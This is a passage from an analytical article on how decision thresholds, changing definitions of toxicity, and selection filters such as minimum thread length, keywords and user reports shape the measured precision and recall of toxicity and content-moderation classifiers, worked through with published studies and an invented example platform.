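| Llama, stepwise prompt | 70.2% / 96.2% | 89.0% / 81.8% | 93.2% / 68.6% | 97.5% / 49.1% |

Recall falls in every row. Precision rises or stays level everywhere except for one small dip, with Qwen and the stepwise prompt between 0.5 and 0.7. The published rates are precise enough to recover the counts behind that row:

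| Qwen's score, stepwise prompt | Conversations | Toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 214 | 22 | 10% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 68 | 61 | 90% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 24 | 24 | 100% |
| 0.7 and above | 53 | 52 | 98% |

The dip comes from one harmless conversation that scored at least 0.7. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 removed 24 correct flags but kept this incorrect one.

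The last column shows the marginal precision of each step down in threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 68 flags, 61 of them correct, and raises recall from 48% to 86%, while precision falls by only four percentage points. Lowering it further to 0.1 adds 214 flags, 192 of them wrong. At that threshold, Qwen flags 359 of the 366 conversations, and its precision is barely above the base rate of 43%. On this test set, 0.3 is clearly the best of the four thresholds.

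Lowering the threshold might not be worthwhile on GitHub as a whole, where Rahman and colleagues found a base rate of 0.76%. If Qwen's recall and false positive rate stayed the same at that base rate, its precision would be about 15% at a threshold of 0.3 and 43% at 0.5. Only 8% of the flags between the two thresholds would be correct, compared with 90% in the test. These figures are rough. The estimate for 0.5 rests on a single false flag in the test, so the true precision could plausibly be 15% or 90%.

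Recall may also be overstated. Imran and colleagues left out 34 conversations because nothing in them signalled the toxicity before it appeared. If Qwen missed all 34, its recall at a threshold of 0.3 would be 71% instead of 86%.

They repeated the test on 308 older GitHub conversations that another team had collected and labelled, 65 of them toxic and 243 not.

| Model and prompt | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
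|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, older prompt | 28.0% / 100% | 80.7% / 70.8% | 87.5% / 43.1% | 95.5% / 32.3% |
| Qwen, stepwise prompt | 23.6% / 100% | 75.3% / 84.6% | 81.6% / 61.5% | 85.7% / 36.9% |
| Llama, older prompt | 59.4% / 87.7% | 74.6% / 72.3% | 80.4% / 63.1% | 85.3% / 44.6% |
| Llama, stepwise prompt | 51.3% / 90.8% | 65.9% / 83.1% | 75.4% / 80.0% | 80.4% / 69.2% |

With the stepwise prompt and a threshold of 0.3, Qwen's recall hardly changed, but its precision fell from 94.5% to 75.3%. The lower base rate, 21% instead of 43%, would alone have lowered precision to about 86%. The rest of the drop comes from the false positive rate, which nearly doubled from 3.9% to 7.4%.

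For Llama with the stepwise prompt, the threshold with the highest F1 was 0.3 in the first dataset and 0.5 in the second. Although the counts are small, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would have flagged 29 more conversations in the first dataset, 21 of them toxic, and 13 more in the second, only 2 of them toxic.

### A better classifier or a different threshold

Changing the threshold moves a classifier along its curve. A better curve requires a classifier that ranks toxic conversations above harmless ones more reliably. A new classifier might catch 80% of toxic conversations with a false positive rate of only 0.5%, which the old one can't do at any threshold. The invented platform would then have 1,600 correct flags and 490 false ones, a precision of 77%.

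Rescaling the scores doesn't change the precision-recall curve if the conversations stay in the same order. If a developer squares every score, for example, a threshold of 0.25 does what 0.5 did before. Comparing two classifiers at the same threshold can therefore mislead. At 0.5, Llama with the stepwise prompt has an F1 of 79% and Qwen has 64%, but at 0.3, Qwen has 90% and Llama has 85%. Qwen's results at 0.5 (98.7% precision and 47.8% recall) are close to Llama's at 0.7 (97.5% and 49.1%) because Qwen gives lower scores in that range.

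The same problem affects the comparison of the two prompts. Imran and colleagues conclude that their stepwise prompt outperforms the older one, and it has the higher F1 with both models at thresholds of 0.3 and above. But Llama's best F1 is 85.0% with the older prompt, at 0.1, and 85.2% with the new one, at 0.3, so the new prompt seems mostly to have raised the scores Llama assigns. Qwen's best F1 differs much more, at 74.7% with the older prompt and 90.1% with the new one. However, Qwen's results with the older prompt go from 44% precision and full recall at 0.1 to 98% precision and 60% recall at 0.3, and the best F1 may lie at a threshold in between, which nobody tested.

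Their test of the prompt's individual steps better separates changes in the precision-recall curve from movement along it. Removing the step that tracks sentiment and tone lowered Qwen's precision at a threshold of 0.3 from 94.5% to 89.8% and its recall from 86.2% to 77.4%. Because both fell, the curve itself probably got worse. Removing the step about each participant's intentions lowered recall to 79.2% but raised precision to 96.2%, roughly as a slightly higher threshold would have. Only the first change was statistically significant.

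Many papers report precision and recall at only one threshold per detector, which can make it impossible to tell a weak classifier from a strict threshold. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), the model Laya reached 72.3% precision but only 6.1% recall on HateXplain, a set of posts labelled for hate speech. With a lower threshold, it might do well, or its precision might fall sharply. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of fan communities around romance video games, compared detectors on posts from the Chinese network Weibo. Perspective had 37% precision and 58% recall, while COLD, a detector built for Chinese, had 81% and 20%. Perspective has the higher F1 at these thresholds, but COLD might have the higher F1 if its threshold were lowered. On the study's Reddit data, Perspective had 25% precision and 39% recall, while OpenAI's moderation service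 had 17% and 6%. A stricter threshold could not raise the recall of OpenAI's service, so it could match Perspective only if a more lenient threshold raised both its recall and its precision.

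## Changing how much toxicity moderators tolerate

Every comparison of decision thresholds uses fixed reference labels. Moderators change those labels when they raise the tolerance threshold, for instance by deciding that insults between regular members are acceptable. Some labels then change from toxic to non-toxic, and none change in the other direction, so the base rate of toxicity falls.

Raising the decision threshold usually increases precision, while raising the tolerance threshold usually decreases it, even though both can be cut-offs on the same scale from 0 to 1 and raising either one sounds more lenient.

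### The same flags under a more tolerant definition

Suppose the invented platform relabels 600 of its 2,000 toxic conversations as non-toxic because they contain only mild insults. At the strict decision threshold, its classifier flagged 150 of these 600. The classifier doesn't change, so it still flags the same 1,490 conversations.

| | Old labels | More tolerant labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic conversations | 2,000 | 1,400 |
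| Correct flags | 1,000 | 850 |
| False flags | 490 | 640 |
| Missed toxic conversations | 1,000 | 550 |
| Precision | 67% | 57% |
| Recall | 50% | 61% |
| False positive rate | 0.50% | 0.65% |

The 150 flags change from true to false positives, so precision drops by 150 / 1,490, or ten percentage points. If the flags stay the same, a more tolerant definition can never raise precision. Recall can rise or fall. It rises if the classifier had flagged a smaller share of the relabelled conversations than of all toxic ones, as it did here (25% against 50%). Recall will probably rise in most cases, because mild toxicity tends to get lower scores. By contrast, raising this platform's decision threshold increased precision and reduced recall.

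The F1 score can also move in either direction. It rises if the share of relabelled conversations that the system had flagged is less than half the old F1. In this example, that share is 25% and half the old F1 is just under 29%, so F1 rises from 57% to 59%. A more tolerant definition will therefore raise the F1 of a system that flags only severe cases and lower the F1 of one that also flags mild cases.

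*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models that screen what people type into chatbots. Annotators sorted 2,000 prompts into five tiers of severity, from benign to extreme. Under the strict labels, everything above benign was unsafe. Under the moderate labels, the low tier also counted as safe, and under the loose labels, so did the next tier. By design, the share of unsafe prompts fell from 50% to 37.5% and then 25%. The table gives F1 under each set of labels for models that were not adjusted between sets.

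| Model | Strict labels | Moderate labels | Loose labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 82.6% | 71.4% | 54.8% |
| WildGuard | 79.0% | 74.8% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, loose setting | 58.0% | 64.7% | 66.7% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 48.3% | 54.0% | 56.6% |

The published scores imply that Qwen3Guard's strict setting flagged at least 74% of the prompts in the low tier, while its loose setting flagged at most about 14%. Treating that tier as acceptable therefore turned many of the strict setting's correct flags into false ones, but mostly removed misses for the loose setting. The same arithmetic applies to social media conversations, although these prompts were requests to a chatbot.

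### Retraining on the new labels

A platform that narrows its definition of toxicity would probably retrain its classifier. Retraining may not restore precision, even if the new classifier separates the two classes as well as the old one did, because fewer conversations now count as toxic.

On the invented platform, the ratio of toxic to non-toxic conversations has fallen from 1 to 49 to about 1 to 70. If the retrained classifier is as good at the new task as the old one was at the old task, it again has a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. It then makes 700 correct flags and 493 false ones, a precision of 59%, which is two percentage points higher than without retraining. To get back to 67% precision at the same recall, the platform would need to cut the false positive rate to about 0.35%.

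The new task might be easier or harder than the old one. Severe abuse is often easier to recognise than mild abuse, but the classifier now must not flag mild insults, which resemble severe abuse more than ordinary conversation does.

### DeTox-Fed's five tolerance settings

Leonidou and colleagues ran this experiment with DeTox-Fed. They raised τ, the cut-off their labelling rule uses to mark a post as toxic, from 0.4 to 0.8 and retrained the classifier at each step, keeping all other settings fixed. The next table gives their published precision and recall. It also gives base rates and false positive rates, which they did not publish. These are estimates calculated from the published scores using the method below.

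| Data | τ | Precision | Recall | Base rate (estimate) | False positive rate (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleroma | 0.4 | 72.3% | 72.3% | 55% | 33% |
| Pleroma | 0.5 | 70.2% | 72.4% | 52% | 33% |
| Pleroma | 0.6 | 67.3% | 72.2% | 49% | 33% |
| Pleroma | 0.7 | 63.4% | 72.3% | 45% | 34% |
| Pleroma | 0.8 | 58.8% | 71.2% | 40% | 34% |
| Mastodon | 0.4 | 86.5% | 78.5% | 67% | 25% |
| Mastodon | 0.5 | 83.0% | 76.5% | 63% | 27% |
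| Mastodon | 0.6 | 82.4% | 75.3% | 59% | 24% |
| Mastodon | 0.7 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 55% | 25% |
| Mastodon | 0.8 | 74.7% | 74.2% | 50% | 25% |

Precision fell by 13.5 points on Pleroma and 11.8 on Mastodon, although macro-F1 changed by less than two points on each. Recall hardly changed on Pleroma and fell by about four points on Mastodon. The drop in precision supports Leonidou and colleagues' conclusion that permissive thresholds make it harder to detect toxic conversations precisely. Their conclusion also suggests that the classifier got worse at telling the two classes apart, but the estimates in the last column show little sign of that.

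The estimates use the fact that precision, recall and macro-F1 together determine all four cells of the error table, up to its overall size. Count everything per toxic conversation, and write P for precision and R for recall:

1. False alarms are a = R(1 − P) / P, and misses are m = 1 − R.
2. With a toxic F1 of 2PR / (P + R), the non-toxic F1 is N = 2 × macro-F1 − toxic F1.
3. With t true negatives, the non-toxic F1 is also 2t / (2t + a + m). Solving for t gives t = N(a + m) / (2(1 − N)).
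4. The base rate is 1 / (1 + t + a), and the false positive rate is a / (t + a).

For Pleroma at τ = 0.8, precision was 58.8%, recall 71.2% and macro-F1 67.8%. The precision and recall imply about 0.50 false alarms and 0.29 misses per toxic conversation, and a toxic F1 of 64.4%. Since macro-F1 is the average of the toxic and non-toxic F1, the non-toxic F1 is 71.2%. This gives t, the number of non-toxic conversations correctly left unflagged per toxic conversation, as 0.97. The base rate of toxic conversations is then 1 / 2.47, or 40%, and the false positive rate is 0.50 / 1.47, or 34%.

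The results are approximate because the published scores are averages over three runs on Pleroma and six on Mastodon, and applying a formula to averages need not give the average result. Recall also varied by up to about three points across the Mastodon runs. Leonidou and colleagues balanced GraphNLI's Pleroma test set so that half its conversations were toxic by GPT's labels. The formulas pass an easy check by returning that base rate, 50.0%, from GraphNLI's published scores on the set.

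The lower base rate of toxic conversations accounts for more than nine tenths of the precision lost between τ = 0.4 and τ = 0.8 on both platforms. If recall and the false positive rate stayed at their τ = 0.4 values and only the base rate fell to its τ = 0.8 level, precision would drop from 72.3% to 59.7% on Pleroma and from 86.5% to 75.4% on Mastodon. It actually dropped to 58.8% on Pleroma and 74.7% on Mastodon. DeTox-Fed therefore separated toxic from non-toxic conversations about as well under the tolerant labels as under the strict ones.

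At τ = 0.8 on Pleroma, the detector still flagged about 49% of conversations, though only 40% were toxic. A higher decision threshold would probably have recovered some precision but lowered recall, but Leonidou and colleagues did not vary it. The experiment also did not test real moderators who had become more tolerant. A moderator who relaxes a rule may allow banter and still object to a veiled threat, whereas raising τ exempts whatever Detoxify scores lowest.

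### Adjusting the decision threshold to match

For each set of labels, Ding and colleagues chose the decision threshold that worked best on separate validation data. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts still fell from 83.0% under the strict labels to 67.1% under the loose ones. The researchers take drops like this as evidence that existing moderation models are brittle.

Part of this drop again comes from the base rate, which halved. A model with 83% precision and 83% recall when half the prompts are unsafe would have an F1 of about 71% at a base rate of 25%, if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same. That would account for 12 of the 16 points, but the figure depends on how the model balances precision and recall, which Ding and colleagues do not report.

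Choosing the threshold by F1 can also produce a useless system. Adjusting LlamaGuard3's threshold raised its F1 under the strict labels from 48.3% to 66.67%, exactly the F1 of a program that flags every prompt when half of them are unsafe. The search had probably found a threshold that flagged every prompt.

A model trained on yes-or-no labels learns to estimate how likely a text is to break one particular rule, so it can score an unmistakable mild insult higher than an ambiguous threat. Ding and colleagues instead trained their own model, FlexGuard, to score severity from 0 to 100. With adjusted thresholds, its F1 on prompts was 84.0% under the strict labels and 78.3% under the loose ones, a smaller drop than expected from the base rate alone. A platform that expects to change its definition of toxicity has good reason to want severity scores.

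### People draw the line in different places

Few platforms set their tolerance as a number. It usually depends on the people who label the data or review the flags, and they often disagree. In the 2021 survey by Kumar and colleagues, five people rated each of 107,620 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". All five gave the same rating to only 15%. Even when the median rating was "not at all toxic", they were unanimous only 28% of the time. Raters would agree more on ordinary traffic, because Kumar and colleagues picked many comments that raters were likely to dispute. They also showed each comment without its conversation, which may have made joking and sarcasm harder to recognise.

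Raters who agree about how toxic a comment is can still disagree about whether it should be removed. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) reanalysed about half a million of these ratings and compared people who had judged the same comments. Women wanted removal in 33% of cases and men in 30%, after adjustment for other traits. Asian respondents wanted it in 39%. Neither women nor Asian respondents rated the comments as more toxic than their counterparts did, but they were less tolerant of the toxicity they perceived.

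Moderators also disagree, even though, unlike crowd workers, they have a community to look after and a rulebook. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million approvals and removals in 24 Reddit communities and found that about one case in seven was disputed, meaning that at least two moderators made opposite decisions. A bot was involved in almost half of the disputes, and the rest were between humans only. When a bot acted first and a human last, the human had nearly always restored something the bot had removed, often through a crude keyword filter. Trolling, where the writer's intent is hard to read, made up nearly 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones.

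These communities volunteered to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so one in seven may be high for Reddit as a whole. But it may also undercount disagreements, since a dispute appears in the logs only if a second moderator looks at the same comment and acts.

Such disagreement limits the score any detector can reach. Suppose one moderator of the invented platform considers 2,000 conversations toxic, and a more tolerant colleague accepts 600 of these. A program that copied the first moderator perfectly would have 70% precision when checked against the second, and a perfect copy of the second would have 70% recall when checked against the first. On the Reddit cases that humans disputed, the best language model Alipour and colleagues tested reached a macro-F1 of 0.51 against the final decision, about what guessing would give on their balanced sample. It reached only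 0.61 on undisputed human decisions.

### Turning several opinions into one label

A detector's developers usually reduce the raters' opinions to a single verdict, and their method also affects how much toxicity is tolerated. One tweet in the survey by Kumar and colleagues got two ratings of "very toxic" and one each of "moderately", "slightly" and "not at all toxic", so its median rating was "moderately toxic". Kumar and colleagues counted this as toxic when they tested classifiers, but with a cut-off at "very toxic" the same tweet would have counted as non-toxic.

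The number of raters who must object matters at least as much. If each of five raters independently has a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic, at least one will do so 83% of the time, a majority 16% of the time, and all five 0.2% of the time. *Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese* (2020) counts a post as toxic if at least one rater does, on the grounds that a post should be flagged if anybody feels uncomfortable with it. Most datasets require a majority, so a detector trained on them will treat many comments as harmless even though a sizeable minority finds them toxic.

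The same people are often in that minority. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared individual annotators with the majority verdict on eight labelling tasks. In the disgust-recognition task, 27 of the 82 annotators agreed with the majority little more often than they would by chance.

Chen and Lee simulated teams of 20 moderators drawn from the survey's respondents. They let one randomly chosen member decide on each comment, then measured how much less toxic each group of users would find the remaining comments. As the share of men in the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity that women perceived fell from 22.5% to 12%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users got less protection than others until about 40% of the team was lesbian, gay or bisexual. When five moderators decided by majority vote, that share rose to roughly 70%, though the voting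 simulations used a model to fill in judgments that respondents had never made. The simulations also leave out written rules, training and appeals, all of which might narrow the gaps.

*ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from annotators who belonged to the group a post was about with ratings from annotators who did not. Neither set of annotators was consistently stricter: outsiders gave lower ratings than insiders to content about Asian people, but higher ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. The two sets disagreed about which posts are toxic, and no single tolerance threshold can represent that disagreement, because moving it leaves the order of the posts unchanged.

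### Fitting the tolerance to a person or a community

One option is to let people choose their own thresholds. Kumar and colleagues looked for the Perspective threshold that best predicted which comments each participant would not want to see. The best common threshold was 37% accurate. Individual thresholds, with a median of 0.61, were 68% accurate on average, which they reported as an 86% improvement. Separate thresholds for demographic groups helped far less, with a maximum improvement of about a fifth for age groups, so age and religion are evidently weak predictors of which comments a person will tolerate.

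The 86% is less impressive than it sounds. Kumar and colleagues chose the common threshold for its F1, and it hid most of the comments. Their figures imply that hiding nothing would have been right roughly 60% of the time, so 68% is a modest gain. Each person had rated only 20 comments, and the study does not describe testing the chosen threshold on separate comments. For participants who would have hidden nothing, the threshold was set to the maximum, which made the filter right almost by definition. For 21.6% of participants, the best threshold was zero, so the filter hid everything from them. Perspective's scores apparently did not rank the comments in line with these participants' preferences.

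More recent systems learn a person's own definition of toxicity instead of moving a cut-off on somebody else's scores, so they can also change how comments are ranked. *PluriHarms* (2026) reports that, for Americans' judgments of how harmful chatbot prompts were, predictions tailored to individual annotators were significantly more accurate than predictions of a consensus. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Zhang and Zhang (2025) put the user's own definition or examples into a language model's prompt and found that one definition or example was enough to personalise the detection of toxicity, spam and negative sentiment. Their tests included annotated Mastodon posts, and the method would be cheap enough for a small Mastodon server.

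The measured gains are smaller for whole communities. *VASTU* (2026) trained models to predict which comments a Reddit community would approve of, a broader question than toxicity. Training on one community's data instead of all communities' data raised ROC area by 0.04 for a simple statistical model and by 0.01 to 0.02 for larger language models. The best model reached 0.74, so even a model trained on a community's own history often ranked a comment its members disliked above one they approved of.

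## Choosing which conversations to score

The decision and tolerance thresholds have no effect on conversations that the classifier never scores. Platforms and researchers leave out many conversations because scoring everything takes a lot of compute or because they expect little toxicity in the ones they skip. They may require a minimum number of posts, search for certain topics, wait for users to complain, or use a model that needs little compute to pick candidates for one that needs more.

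Such a selection filter usually raises the base rate, and it can make the remaining conversations easier or harder to classify. Suppose the invented platform scores only conversations with at least ten posts. Of its 100,000 conversations, 20,000 qualify, including 800 of the 2,000 toxic ones. Suppose also that the strict threshold still gives a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.5% for these conversations.

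| | No filter | Ten-post minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations scored | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Toxic conversations scored | 2,000 | 800 |
| Base rate | 2% | 4% |
| Correct flags | 1,000 | 400 |
| False flags | 490 | 96 |
| Precision | 67% | 81% |
| Recall among scored conversations | 50% | 50% |
| Recall among all toxic conversations | 50% | 20% |

Precision rises by 14 points even though the classifier is no better at telling toxic conversations from harmless ones. If long harmless conversations were harder to recognise and the false positive rate among them were 1%, the classifier would produce 192 false flags, and precision would be 68%, almost the same as without the filter.

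The last row is end-to-end recall, the share of all toxic conversations that the whole system flags:

**end-to-end recall = share of toxic conversations that pass the filter × recall among those that pass**

Overall recall here is 40% × 50% = 20%. Published recall figures often leave out the first factor because the test set contains only conversations that passed the filter.

### DeTox-Fed with three minimum lengths

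Leonidou and colleagues trained and tested DeTox-Fed on conversations with more than one post, more than five, and at least ten, using labels from their default rule. The base rates and false positive rates below are again estimates calculated from precision, recall and macro-F1.

| Data | Posts | Precision | Recall | Base rate (estimate) | False positive rate (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
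| Pleroma | more than 1 | 53.7% | 72.5% | 34% | 32% |
| Pleroma | more than 5 | 70.2% | 72.4% | 52% | 33% |
| Pleroma | at least 10 | 82.9% | 73.9% | 70% | 36% |
| Mastodon | more than 1 | 46.0% | 66.5% | 29% | 32% |
| Mastodon | more than 5 | 68.6% | 68.4% | 51% | 32% |
| Mastodon | at least 10 | 83.6% | 76.7% | 63% | 26% |

The estimates give little support to Leonidou and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the Pleroma results, that toxicity is easier to detect in longer conversations. Recall hardly changed, and the false positive rate rose slightly. If both had stayed at their values in the first row while the base rate rose to 70%, precision would have reached 84%, slightly higher than DeTox-Fed achieved.

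It also helps to compare precision with the base rate, which is the precision of a program that flags every conversation. DeTox-Fed's precision was 20 points above the base rate with the loosest filter and 13 points above it with the strictest. With the ten-post minimum, flagging every conversation would have given a higher F1 for the toxic class than DeTox-Fed did, 82% against 78%.

On Mastodon, the higher base rate alone would have raised precision from 46% to 78%. The other five points or so came from better detection, with a lower false positive rate and a recall ten points higher. Nearly all of this improvement appeared between the five-post and ten-post filters.

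That step also reduced the number of servers with enough labelled conversations from 12 to 5, so the remaining servers may have been easier. Another Mastodon experiment by Leonidou and colleagues helps separate this effect from that of conversation length. It evidently used their default minimum of ten posts. They state that the default was ten on Pleroma and five on Mastodon, but the server counts and scores match the reverse. In this experiment, they trained on 200 labelled conversations per server instead of 500, which allowed 12 servers to take part. Recall was 75% and the false positive rate about 30%. Both are better than with the five-post filter, which also left 12 servers, so longer conversations do seem somewhat easier on Mastodon.

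Saveski and colleagues (2021) used the opening of a Twitter conversation to predict whether the rest would be more toxic than usual. They balanced the labels, so the base rate stayed at half. Accuracy fell as they extended the opening from 10 replies to 100, most clearly in conversations around news outlets. They required each conversation to be at least twice as long as the opening, which cut the number of eligible news conversations from 149,000 to 36,000. They suggest that this left too little training data, and that their way of defining the labels made the task harder for longer openings.

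Requiring a minimum number of posts could still raise the base rate on Twitter, where toxic conversations tended to have larger reply trees. But this filter would keep large trees regardless of their structure, and among those of similar size, trees with more back-and-forth between participants were less toxic than trees in which most people replied directly to the first tweet.

Long threads can also contain more of the features that cause a particular detector to make errors, such as the word "you" in the news comments that Yue studied. Of the harmless comments that opened a thread, 23% contained a second-person word, compared with 61% of the harmless comments at least six replies down.

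### What the ten-post minimum leaves out

Pleroma conversations average only 2.2 posts, so few of them can pass the filter's ten-post minimum. Each of the 1.38 million conversations has at least one post, which leaves 1.70 million of the 3.08 million posts. A conversation needs nine more posts to reach ten, so at most 189,000 conversations, or 14%, can have ten or more. The same calculation gives at most 5% for Mastodon.

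The filter also excludes whole servers. The number of Pleroma servers with enough conversations for the experiment fell from 408 to 287 and then to 159. According to Leonidou and colleagues, earlier work found that small servers benefit most from sharing models. These servers are presumably the first to drop out.

Leonidou and colleagues do not report what share of the toxic conversations passed the filter, but the base rates show how it relates to the share of all conversations that passed:

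**share of toxic conversations that pass = share of all conversations that pass × base rate after / base rate before**

On Pleroma, 34% of conversations with at least one reply were toxic, compared with 70% of those with at least ten posts. A toxic conversation was therefore about twice as likely as an average one to meet the ten-post minimum. If 20% of the conversations with a reply met it, about 40% of the toxic ones would too. DeTox-Fed's recall was 74% on conversations that met the minimum, so its end-to-end recall would be about 30%, compared with 72% when no minimum was applied. These figures are rough because the set of servers also changed.

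The ten-post filter raised precision more than the classifier did. By the same estimates, a toxic conversation on Pleroma was 4.6 times as likely as a harmless one to reach ten posts. Among conversations of at least ten posts, DeTox-Fed flagged toxic ones 2.1 times as often as harmless ones. Part of the filter's advantage comes from the default labelling rule, which is more likely to label long conversations toxic.

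A filter that keeps only long conversations removes two-post conversations in which someone's post gets a single vicious reply, and no decision threshold can recover them. A moderator with limited time might still reasonably begin with long conversations.

### Topics and keywords

Researchers often search for specific topics or words because random samples contain few toxic conversations. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that random sampling is representative but inefficient, since fewer than 3% of tweets are hateful, and that more efficient methods produce a biased dataset.

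Leonidou and colleagues collected their Mastodon data through a topic search, following replies only two levels down and keeping at most 200 per root post. They used no topic search on Pleroma, yet the estimated base rate was higher there at every minimum length. The platforms differ in too many ways to tell how much the search raised the Mastodon rate.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much detectors' results on selected data can differ from their results on ordinary traffic. People labeled 240,000 random tweets from a single day, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and on average 0.7% were hateful. Publicly available detectors averaged 40% precision on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

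Some of this gap comes from the base rate. Random scoring would have an average precision of about 0.7% on the random tweets, so the detectors did much better than chance even there. The random tweets were also harder to classify. Offensive but non-hateful tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language, and made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample.

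The academic datasets also contained a different mix of hate from real tweets. In eight of the twelve languages and countries, political hate made up a larger share of the hateful tweets than of the datasets. Detectors did better where the datasets' targets resembled those in real tweets, with a correlation of 0.76, but the amount of labelled data was not significantly related to performance. The results for individual countries are uncertain. The Kenyan sample, for example, contained only 31 hateful tweets.

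On a live platform, a keyword filter excludes toxic conversations that use none of the listed words and lets in harmless ones that quote or discuss abuse. Tonneau and colleagues found many quotations of abuse among the harmless tweets that scored highest. The false positive rate is therefore probably higher among keyword matches than in ordinary traffic, which offsets some of the benefit of the higher base rate.

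### User reports

A platform can also wait for its users to report a conversation. In *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, Enock, Margetts and Bright (2025) showed Americans a feed of invented comments and asked them to flag those they would normally report. In four of their five experiments, each with about 320 people, participants flagged 47% to 60% of the abusive comments and 1% to 3% of the mildly critical ones.

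If users of the invented platform reported 50% of the toxic conversations and 2% of the others, the classifier would score 1,000 toxic and 1,960 harmless conversations. The base rate would be 34% instead of 2%. If the strict threshold kept its usual recall and false positive rate, precision would be 98% and end-to-end recall 25%. The real precision would probably be lower, because reported harmless conversations are likely to look more toxic than most harmless ones.

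The size of the audience matters too. Suppose ten people read each conversation, each reader independently reports it with the same probabilities as above, and one report is enough for it to pass the filter. Nearly all toxic conversations would then pass, but so would 18% of the harmless ones, and the base rate among the conversations that pass would be only 10%. A platform can counter this by requiring more reports for conversations with more readers.

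People report harmful content less often outside experiments. Enock and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, in which only 20% of internet users had reported the last harmful content they came across. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, add that some users do not report harmful content because they were looking for it. At Pinterest, where they work, violating content's share of views correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

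People also report abuse more often when it targets their own side. In the experiment about abortion, participants flagged 65% of the abuse aimed at women who shared their view and 54% of the abuse aimed at women who did not. The relative difference was larger for mild criticism, which participants in the four experiments flagged four to nine times as often when it was about their own group. Harmless criticism of whichever group reports most would therefore be overrepresented among the conversations the classifier scores.

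Leonidou and colleagues suggest using DeTox-Fed both to assess reported conversations and to find toxic ones that nobody has reported. Its precision would probably differ greatly between these uses, but their experiments selected conversations by length and did not measure precision for either use. According to *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025), reports remain the main way platforms learn of harmful behaviour in private spaces, so a platform may have little choice there but to score only reported conversations.

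### A cheap model before an expensive one

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage system for videos on TikTok. The first stage compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk examples and filters out 97.5% of the traffic. A much larger model examines the rest, so the system needs only 1.5% of the computing power it would take to run that model on everything. In a live test, precision rose by 19% and the number of moderation actions by 41%.

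Wang and colleagues tested the large model on 50,000 videos that had all passed the first stage. Its best F1 of 61% therefore does not account for violations that the first stage discarded. They acknowledge a risk of missed detections but do not report the first stage's recall.

Results for text suggest that this recall can be low. Tonneau and colleagues ranked their random tweets by the best public detector's score. For most languages and countries, the top 1% contained only 20% to 40% of the hateful tweets, and the top 10% contained 70% to 90%. For Turkish, the top 10% contained only 40%. In *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian tweets, the figures were 60% for the top 1% and 76% for the top 10%.

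If a first stage passes 1% of tweets and these include 30% of the hate, the base rate rises from 0.7% to 21%, but end-to-end recall cannot exceed 30%. If it passes 10% of tweets and these include 80% of the hate, the recall limit rises to 80%, but the base rate is only 5.6% and the second stage has to process ten times as many tweets. For English, that would have been 5.1 million tweets a day. Better detectors than those available in 2024 would raise both the recall limit and the base rate.

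For this reason, the first stage needs a lenient decision threshold. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) used classifiers tuned for high recall to nominate Reddit comments, and people then made the final decision. In such a system, the first stage has already mistakenly flagged every harmless comment that reaches the second, so the second stage's false positive rate will usually be higher than on random comments.

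A first stage can pass uncertain cases to a larger model instead of discarding them. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a small model that screens text going into and coming out of chatbots. It classifies the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a model about 50 times its size. When the researchers raised the required confidence from 0.95 to 0.99, the share of prompts sent to the large model rose from 43% to 62%. Precision rose from 77.4% to 81.1% and recall from 65.0% to 70.2%. Both can rise because the same texts are still classified, but the better model classifies more of them.

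### Checking what the filter rejected

No test on filtered conversations can measure end-to-end recall. Someone also has to look at a sample of the rejected ones.

Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, took two samples for this reason. They agreed with 83.7% of the labels on 1,000 posts that the social network Bluesky had marked as harmful. They also read 1,000 random posts and found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as Bluesky had labelled, which gives a recall of 22%. Anyone who had examined only the labelled posts would have thought the system worked very well. Most of Bluesky's labels concern sexual content, so neither figure measures how well it detects toxicity in particular.

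Random samples of rejected conversations have to be large. On the invented platform, the ten-post filter rejects 80,000 conversations, of which 1,200, or 1.5%, are toxic. A random sample of 1,000 rejected conversations would contain about 15 toxic ones. That result would be compatible with roughly 670 to 1,980 toxic conversations among all those rejected, so the share of toxic conversations that pass the filter could be anywhere from 29% to 54%.

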